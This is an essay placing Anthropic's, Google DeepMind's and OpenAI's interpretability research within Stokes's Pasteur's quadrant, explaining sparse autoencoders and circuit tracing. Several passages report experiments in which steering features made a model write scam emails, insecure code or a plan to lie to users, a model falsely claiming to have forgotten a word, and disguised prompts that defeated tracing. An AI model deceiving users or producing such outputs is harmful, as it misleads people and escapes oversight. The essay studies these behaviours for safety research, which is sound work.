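# Interpretability programs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as use-inspired basic science

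## Use-inspired basic science and the three interpretability programs

Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal computations to explain its behavior in terms of identifiable parts and their interactions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI systems, all employ researchers to do this work. Much of it resembles natural science: researchers observe a system that nobody understands, propose mechanisms and run experiments to test them. But the researchers work for firms that sell the models they study, and the firms justify the expense largely by the research's expected usefulness. People who know how a model works should be better able to notice when it deceives them, correct it, and predict what it will do in untested situations.

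Science policy scholars call this mixture use-inspired basic research, a term from the political scientist Donald Stokes. In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes (1997) argued that the wish to understand and the wish to be useful often motivate the same research. He had government funding of science in mind, so his scheme needs adjusting to fit a company.

### Stokes's scheme

Stokes was answering Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the American government's research office during the Second World War. In *Science the Endless Frontier*, a report that President Roosevelt had requested, Bush (1945) wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" and called it "the pacemaker of technological progress." Together the two statements gave rise to what policy writers call the linear model, in which knowledge travels in only one direction. Scientists make discoveries out of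 curiosity, applied researchers take them up, engineers develop them, and factories turn them into products.

On this view, a company is an unlikely place for basic science. Bush observed that most research in industry and government applied existing knowledge to practical problems. He wanted public money to go to universities and research institutes because they were under the least pressure for quick results. He also warned that applied research drives out pure research when the two are mixed.

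In *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk for the 50th anniversary of Bush's report, Stokes used Louis Pasteur's career as a counterexample to this view. The mature Pasteur never did a study without an application. He founded microbiology while working on diseases of silkworms and farm animals, spoiled wine and milk, and rabies. On a line from basic to applied research, Pasteur belongs at both ends, and placing him in the middle would suggest that he cared only moderately about either goal. Stokes therefore bent the line at its midpoint into a right angle to make two axes, one for whether research seeks fundamental understanding and the other for whether considerations of use inspire it.

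| | Use does not inspire it | Use inspires it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no application in mind when he looked for a model of the atom. Thomas Edison wanted commercial electric light and allowed his staff no time to ask what their observations meant. He once noticed a strange effect while heating a filament in a vacuum, wrote it down and carried on. Stokes repeats a historian's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of the electron if he had stopped to think about the effect.

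Stokes did not name the remaining cell, but he insisted that some research belongs in it. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes the book's example, the systematic work on the markings and incidence of species behind Peterson's guide to North American birds, which came from curiosity about particular things. Some interpretability work could also belong in this cell, since a catalog of what thousands of neurons respond to can be careful and complete without explaining anything general or helping anyone. A 2026 conference abstract, *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, proposes the name "Fermi's quadrant" for work that turns existing knowledge into something people want, as nuclear physicists did with the atom bomb. Stokes's cell is different because it excludes work done with a use in mind, such as building a bomb.

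Readers disagree about whether Stokes thought Pasteur's cell was the best one. *RIP*, a later critique of the basic/applied division in Issues in Science and Technology, says he did. Klahr calls this a widespread mistake and notes that the diagram has no arrows toward the upper right; Stokes drew a second diagram in which research of each kind can lead to any other. Klahr seems right about the scheme, though Stokes did tell his audience that a realistic science policy would put more weight on Pasteur's kind of work. The neutral reading is safer for judging a company's research, because the cells sort research by what inspired it, and inspiration is a poor guide to results. Bohr's ideas changed the world even though he wasn't pursuing a use, and a team can work toward a use for years without delivering it.

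One of Stokes's own examples came from a company laboratory. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric, became fascinated by the surfaces of the electronic components the firm made. His explanation of their physics won him a Nobel Prize and gave General Electric patents that secured its market position for years. Nobody had seen such surfaces before industry produced them, so the technology gave the science its subject. Neural networks fit this pattern well. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on recent interpretability research, compares them to steam engines, which people used for a long time without knowing why they worked, and whose study gave rise to thermodynamics.

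### Three motives in a company laboratory

For Langmuir's employer, "use" meant better components to sell. At an AI company, it covers at least two aims, which can diverge. One is safety, which means lowering the chance that a model does serious harm, including harm that no customer would notice or pay to prevent. The other is commerce, which includes sales and anything that helps them indirectly, such as a good reputation among regulators, investors and recruits. Stokes had two motives, understanding and use, and dividing use into safety and commerce makes three.

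They are hard to separate because the same result often serves more than one. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated sheet for business customers, combines them on a single page. It first states that nobody understands how large language models work and calls this a fundamental problem for AI safety. It then offers enterprises more precise control over a model's outputs, improved safety, and readiness for regulation, with an audit trail that a bank could use to justify a model's decisions. Under safety it lists warnings about deceptive models, but also fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), which is as much a matter of product quality. A company's use of the word "safety" in an announcement is therefore weak evidence of why it does the research. Stronger evidence would be a company paying for work whose benefit its customers could never see, or dropping research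 that had scientific interest but no buyer. Commercial pressure also grew when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that day in *AI #195*.

A researcher's motive need not match the employer's, either. Someone may join a team out of curiosity, describe the work to colleagues as safety research, and draw a salary that the company regards as a marketing expense. Statements of purpose are evidence, but weak evidence, and it helps to put three more concrete questions to each project:

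1. Why did the researchers choose this problem over others?
2. What payoff did they or their company promise, and by when?
3. What arrived?

A team's choice of problems reveals more about its motives than a mission statement does, because choosing one problem means giving up another. A deadline also matters, because without one nobody can show that a promise has failed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favors work likely to affect safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, so outsiders can check whether it does.

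A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's team, raised a serious objection to judging research this way: it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would change, especially before he had invented it, and a rule limiting him to plans with results within ten years would have served him badly. This is close to Bush's position, and it means that a missing payoff does not show that the science was bad. It is a weaker defense for a company that justified the work by promising a particular payoff.

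### Why trained networks are opaque

A programmer writes an ordinary program line by line and can usually say what each line is for. A neural network is trained instead. Engineers lay out many simple arithmetic units and the connections between them, and each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. They then show the network examples and repeatedly nudge every weight in whichever direction makes the output a little better. The finished weights work, but no person chose them. The Catholic Herald's *The machine in the garden* reports that Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with the field, compares the process to a garden trellis: engineers build the structure and create the conditions, and something then grows along it.

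The network is opaque because its numbers come without labels, even though whoever runs it can read every one of them. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviews the field's methods, puts the scale of a modern system at millions of neurons and trillions of connections.

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and passes each piece through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for that piece, called the activation. A neuron is a unit that computes one number. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept. Sometimes they did, but often they found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous one, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

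The usual explanation starts from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. A direction here means a fixed proportion among the activations of many neurons. A layer with two neurons has only two perpendicular directions, but it can store more than two features if their directions need not be exactly perpendicular. Researchers call it superposition when a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

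Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features: a place name, sarcasm and a code error. The layer can point the features 120 degrees apart, with the place name at (1, 0), sarcasm at (−0.5, 0.87) and the code error at (−0.5, −0.87). When several features are active, their lists add up to the layer's activation. Multiplying a feature's list by the activation, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present.

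| What is in the text | Activation | Place name | Sarcasm | Code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place name only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Place name and sarcasm | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the scheme works perfectly as long as the network treats negative readings as absence, and many networks contain a step that turns negative numbers into zero. When two are active, each reads at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement is still useful because most features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain two or more. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, enough for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two can be far smaller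 than in this example.

The example also shows why looking at single neurons is misleading. The first neuron has a value of −0.5 for both sarcasm and a code error, so that value alone can't distinguish them. If networks store concepts this way, researchers have to recover the directions before they can interpret an activation. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features.

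Features in one layer feed features in the next, and a circuit is a connected set of features that carries out an identifiable computation. In the image network that Olah and Cammarata studied, one circuit combined wheel and window detectors into a car detector. Finding a circuit means explaining part of the network's behavior, so this part of the field is closest to Bohr's and Pasteur's kinds of research.

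Steering means changing a model's behavior by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations while it runs. In the two-neuron layer, a sarcastic text has activation (−0.5, 0.87), and adding the place-name direction twice changes it to (1.5, 0.87). This raises the place-name reading to 1.5, as intended, but also lowers the sarcasm reading from 1 to 0. When a layer stores more features than it has neurons, their directions overlap, so steering one feature strongly is likely to change others.

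A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To build one for sarcasm, a researcher collects sarcastic and sincere texts, records the model's activations on them, and averages each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and the probe flags any new text whose activation lies far enough along it. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dumbest possible technique and also a workhorse of the field. The researcher learns little about how the model works, and the probe's reliability depends on the examples used to build it. Texts that show sarcasm in one setting may yield a direction that misses it in another. In Stokes's terms, building a probe can be pure applied research, like Edison's, because the probe may work well enough to install even if the researcher doesn't know why it works.

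### A dispute about superposition

In late 2026, people who had helped establish the superposition hypothesis criticized it. Cammarata, who studied neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, argues that the field misread its founding evidence. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in an image network that appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main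 function. OpenAI's 2023 project, which he had started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Those two percentages come from different models and different measures. Zvi makes this point in *I Can See Everything* and judges the essay a solid contribution that its admirers have oversold. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship program, provide separate support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For instance, one neuron in a Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one asking who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron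 contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

If these findings hold up, the companies spent several years building tools to separate features that were less entangled than they believed. The idea that features are directions would still hold. Probes and steering would also still work, because neither depends on why single neurons are hard to interpret.

### The three teams

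The three programs all descend from Olah's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that most people in the field assumed for decades that neural networks were black boxes, and that Olah was one of the first to attempt a systematic program to open them. Amodei acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colors his account. Olah began the work at Google, where he developed ways to picture what a neuron in an image network responds to, and continued it at OpenAI. *Zoom In*, which he published there in 2020 with Cammarata and four colleagues, proposed that researchers could study features and circuits in a network much as biologists study cells. Olah and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and he continued the program there.

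Anthropic's team has been part of the company from the beginning, and its best-known member is a founder. Its online journal, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, has papers going back to December 2021. The early papers moved Olah's approach from image networks to language models. They also studied toy networks small enough for researchers to work out fully how polysemantic neurons arise. Lindsey, who wrote the team's statement of priorities in December 2026, says the team has historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Few company laboratories have had a goal so close to Bohr's cell, though Anthropic always attached a safety purpose to that goal.

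Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Before moving there, he co-wrote the Anthropic team's December 2021 paper. *Neel Nanda*, a profile from MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, says the team aims to use a model's internals to make it safer, for example by detecting deception or monitoring deployed systems. According to the profile, Nanda has done less basic science since he grew more pessimistic, from mid-2024 on, about completely reverse-engineering networks. Eight people, including Nanda and Lewis Smith, signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, which gives a rough idea of the team's size. Its reach is wider because Nanda has supervised about 50 researchers through MATS. The teams also follow each other's work closely. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda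 said his thinking was influenced by an Anthropic study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

OpenAI had the field's leading group and lost its leader to a competitor. Cammarata stayed for a time and started the 2023 project that used one language model to explain the neurons of another, which he published with Steven Bills, Dan Mossing and others. Leo Gao was first author of OpenAI's main interpretability papers of 2024 and 2025. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026, and that under one of them Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyze the internals of its models. The researchers' main task is to monitor and debug training runs.

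## Anthropic's attempt to break Claude into readable parts

Between September 2022 and March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published a series of papers, each relying on the one before. The series began with the question of why single neurons are hard to interpret and ended with diagrams of how one of Anthropic's commercial Claude language models arrives at a particular word.

### Toy networks and a first dictionary

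In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough that they could see everything that happened inside. In one experiment, a network had to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them. The researchers controlled how often each feature appeared. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. It stored more than two when the features were rare, with some interference between them, much as in the three-feature layer described earlier.

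The experiment showed that ordinary training can produce superposition and that rare features encourage it. It couldn't show how much superposition a real language model contains, because the researchers had invented the features. The criticism that Cammarata and others published in late 2026 concerns real models, so it doesn't undermine the toy-model result. It matters more for the later papers, which treated superposition as a major obstacle in real models.

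Neurons in language models can be as hard to read as the cat-and-car neuron in the image network. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes one in a small model that was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to look for better units. They trained it on a one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The layer had 512 neurons, and the autoencoder split it into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

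At about the same time, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), a group outside Anthropic, applied the same method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They also started from the superposition hypothesis. By May 2024, Cunningham was an author on Anthropic's next paper.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features while it learns to rewrite activations with them. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

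fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i and bᵢ is a single number. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that gave the readings in the previous section. Taking the maximum with zero removes negative readings, so most features end up with a strength of exactly zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

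Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a list of constants. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The double bars stand for the length of a list. The first term, the reconstruction error, grows as the rebuilt activation differs more from the original. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

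The two-neuron layer from that section, for example, stores a place name at (1, 0), sarcasm at (−0.5, 0.87) and a code error at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose training has found these three directions, the encoder and decoder both use them, b and c are zero, and λ is 0.1.

| | Place name only | Place name and sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Readings before negatives become zero | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
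| Feature strengths | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Rebuilt activation x̂ | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.35 |

In the text with two features, the autoencoder identifies the right ones but at half their proper strength, so it accounts for only 75% of the activation's squared length. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but a place name alone would then wrongly come out as (2, 0). An autoencoder of this form can't get both cases right, so some error remains even with a perfect dictionary.

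The example also shows why the penalty is necessary. The three directions cancel when they appear in equal amounts, so strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 also rebuild (1, 0) exactly. That description includes sarcasm and a code error that the text doesn't contain. Its penalty is 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the description with one feature, so training favors the one-feature description.

The penalty also makes strengths smaller than they should be, which researchers call feature shrinkage. For the activation (1, 0), the lowest possible loss comes from a strength of 0.95 rather than 1, because the reduction in the penalty slightly outweighs the increase in error. Several groups later changed the penalty to reduce this effect. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction. Without that factor, training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length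 of every direction, without making the description any sparser.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

After 2023, the team's main worry was that a method tested on a one-layer network would not work on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three dictionaries of different sizes on activations from halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

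| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads). In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals. A description based on features might therefore have left out up to 35% of the variance in the activations in the middle of the model.

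The researchers had no accepted way to measure how good a dictionary was. They used the training loss as a substitute and wrote that they had little confidence that it was the best one. But the loss fell predictably as they used more computing power, so scaling the method looked like an engineering problem that money could solve.

A label such as "errors in code" is only a guess about what a feature represents, and the team tested these guesses in two ways. One was to check whether the concept was present when the feature was active. For each of four features with simple meanings, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 examples matched the label on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations nearly always matched, and weak ones often didn't. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to determine whether a feature is active whenever its concept appears. This matters for safety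 because a deception feature that fires only on deception could still miss most of it.

The other test was to change a feature's strength and watch the output. One feature in the smallest dictionary responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the feature to three times its maximum strength, the model reported an error in correct code. When they forced it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that the faulty program would have produced without its bug. Both results are hard to explain unless the feature is part of how the model handles code errors. Anthropic later used the same technique on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a public demonstration.

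Templeton and colleagues also tested whether their features simply matched individual neurons. They compared a random set of features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of the features the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Features also scored higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability, but those tests judged neurons only by the text that makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap later found that many neurons look coherent when researchers also consider what the neurons add to the output, which suggests that the tests underestimated how interpretable neurons are.

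### Features for deception, weapons and flattery

Templeton and colleagues found many features in the dictionaries with an obvious connection to safety, including features for security holes in code, hidden backdoors, bioweapons, scam emails, gender bias, flattery, secrecy, and an AI biding its time while hiding its strength. The backdoor feature also responded to pictures of hidden cameras, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

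Steering again showed that the features affect behavior. Setting the unsafe-code feature to five times its maximum made the model write a program that copied text into a space one byte too small, a classic security hole. Setting the scam feature to ten times its maximum made it write a fraudulent request for money, which it normally refused to do. Raising the secrecy feature made it write a plan to lie to the user.

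One experiment came close to a practical use. The researchers told the model to forget a word, and it answered that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word on request. Just before the false answer, a feature for inner conflict was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum, the model answered that it still had the word and repeated it. Raising a feature for honesty had the same effect. However, the researchers already knew that the original answer was false and looked for a feature that would change it. An auditor would have to start from an active feature and use it to find a lie that nobody has noticed.

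Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety." A model needs a representation of lying to read a novel, so the presence of a deception feature is no evidence that the model deceives anyone. Extreme steering is also weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use, because it pushes the model into states it might never reach by itself.

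Later work weakened the idea that a dictionary lists a model's concepts. In 2025, Anthropic's team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries made the features narrower. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, which might leave a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A larger dictionary captures more of the activation, but it can also divide concepts in ways that lower the training loss but make the features less useful to a reader. Google DeepMind's team later reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks.

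### From a list of features to a computation

A dictionary shows what a model represents at one point in the network, but reveals little about the steps between a question and the model's answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presented a method for tracing those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), published the same day, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

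A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word of the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons and process the information at a single word. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, so it describes the model's state at one point in the computation. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input.

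Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the prediction is

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃ a₁ + D₂→₃ a₂ + D₃→₃ a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the features that read from layers 1, 2 and 3, and each D holds the directions in which those features write to layer 3. Training again balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. This penalty levels off for strong features, so a feature that is already strong pays little for becoming stronger. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on the average token.

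Features that write to many layers make the resulting diagrams shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. However, Claude may actually use such a chain, in which case the shorter diagram is easier to read but less accurate.

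Researchers then replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. On its own, it only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test cases were harder than average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still uses the 50% figure to describe how closely such replacements match the original.

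To study a particular prompt, researchers run the original model, record which words its attention layers drew on, and fix those attention patterns in the copy. They also correct the transcoder's error at each layer. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Each layer's correction appears in the final diagram as an error node, which affects other parts but has no readable meaning.

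The diagram is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The value of an arrow between two features is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight, which depends on how much of the first feature's output the second one takes in. If a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, the arrow's value is 1.2. Because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns, the values of all arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If the total input to "say Austin" is 2, the arrow from "Texas" accounts for 60% of it.

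Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behavior. Researchers then label each remaining feature by reading examples of text on which it is active, and group similar features by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. Or its training text might have contained enough sentences that mention Dallas, capitals and Austin for it to produce the answer without identifying the state.

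Lindsey and colleagues found both in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, while the word "capital" strengthened features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together strengthened features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also included a shortcut that skipped Texas.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. They fixed their labels and groups before the tests. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

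In the most convincing test, the team replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, because the sentence doesn't mention California or any city in it. The result shows that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, but not how much of the original answer depended on that step and how much on the memorized link.

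Some of the other evidence from such tests is weaker than it looks. The researchers hold the features before a chosen layer at altered values, so changes there automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat changes in the model's final output, such as the change to "Sacramento," as the best evidence.

*ADAG* (2026) reports that another group, Arora and colleagues, has since traced a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic released its tracing tools in May 2025. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts them, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind.

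In another case, Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

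### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published cases from that quarter, and wrote that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples show that certain mechanisms exist but give little indication of how common they are.

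Several measurements help explain the low success rate. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small research model and 21.7% for Haiku, so the method was less accurate on the model people used. In one graph that the team offered as representative, taken from the research model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in both the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences grew with each layer after that, so long chains of reasoning in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

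Because the method holds attention fixed, its graphs can also miss steps that depend on attention. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. In the graph, the answer "B" came from a feature that responds to text following "(b)" and was active on the correct option. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that in many such cases the graphs were "essentially useless." Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

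The team also couldn't trace why Haiku refused a disguised request for a program that steals passwords. The request had misspelled words and scrambled capital letters, and nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes. The text was unlike the transcoder's training data, which made large errors likely. People who attack a model choose unusual text on purpose, so a method that works worst on such text will tend to fail on the requests that a safety team most needs to understand.

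Labels can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels for arithmetic features, because they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabeled many features after reading ordinary examples. They had labeled one "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They asked how much worse such mistakes must be for features that represent dozens of shades of refusal, where no complete check exists.

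This takes a lot of human work. Even after a program has removed the least important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher has to read examples for each feature that seems to matter, decide what it does in this particular prompt, group it with others, and then design interventions. The team tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, and human labels were generally more reliable than automatic ones. Researchers can reasonably do this much work for a case study of one sentence, but a company that wants to check millions of conversations can't, so *ADAG* tries to automate the grouping and description.

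Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's small open models, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training data, they estimated 3,844 hours. A company has to do this training only once per model, but it releases new models often.

### How far safety shaped the choice of problems

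The table sets the payoffs that the team had in mind beside the main limits that it acknowledged.

| Work | Hoped-for payoff | Acknowledged limits |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer dictionary, 2023 | A way to break complex networks into understandable parts | A tiny model, and doubt that the method would scale |
| Sonnet dictionaries, 2024 | Knowing reliably whether a model is lying, and stopping help with bioweapons | Missing features, no rigorous test of whether features match the model's computation, no proven safety use |
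| Circuit tracing, 2025 | Judging whether models are fit for their purpose, and noticing worrying reasoning that the output hides | Insight on a quarter of prompts, missing attention, unreadable errors, heavy manual work |

The hopes grew more specific between 2023 and 2024, and the method improved at every step. The 2024 hopes did not come true in these papers. Templeton and colleagues placed them "in the long run", without giving a date.

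Safety clearly influenced which models the team studied. A scientist who only wanted to know how networks represent concepts could have stayed with small models, which are cheaper and easier to understand completely. Templeton and colleagues explain that a method confined to small models could not contribute to safety in practice, so scaling it became a major priority. They then applied it to the version of Sonnet that customers were using. Commercial interest appears to have mattered less. The team kept the model's size secret for what it called safety and competitive reasons, but nothing in the papers suggests that it chose its experiments to improve a product.

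Safety had less influence on what the team did with those models. The team trained the 2024 dictionaries on general text that contained no conversations between a user and an assistant. If its immediate aim had been to catch Claude deceiving users, it would have started with such conversations. The researchers picked the middle layer because they expected to find interesting concepts there, and they looked for safety-related features only after building the dictionary. In 2025 they studied harmful requests and a model with a hidden goal, but also poetry, addition and state capitals. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and judge it by a scientific standard, the discoveries it makes possible.

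The team can reasonably answer that nobody knew in advance which mechanisms would matter for safety, and that a tool that finds only what its makers expect would miss an unexpected danger. The rhyming couplet supports this view, because the method revealed planning where the researchers had predicted none, and safety researchers worry about hidden planning. By that reasoning, a simple sentence about Dallas is a sensible place to start because its answer is easy to check.

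The argument justifies starting with easy cases, but a program that aims at safety must also test its tools on hard ones. The disguised request for a password stealer was one of these hard cases. The team reported it as a limitation for future research to address, and chose its main examples from prompts on which the method worked. In Stokes's terms, the program belongs in Pasteur's cell because a practical aim determined its direction and scale, although its individual experiments were often closer to Bohr's.

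## Golden Gate Claude and other public demonstrations

On May 23, 2024, two days after publishing the Sonnet dictionaries, Anthropic let the public use a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept one of the dictionary features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, far above its normal strength. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), called this a research demonstration and warned that the model might behave in "jarring" ways. Anthropic removed the model from its Claude website after 24 hours.

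The altered model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross. Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked what form it takes, but in an example from Anthropic's general-audience summary of the research, the altered model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…".

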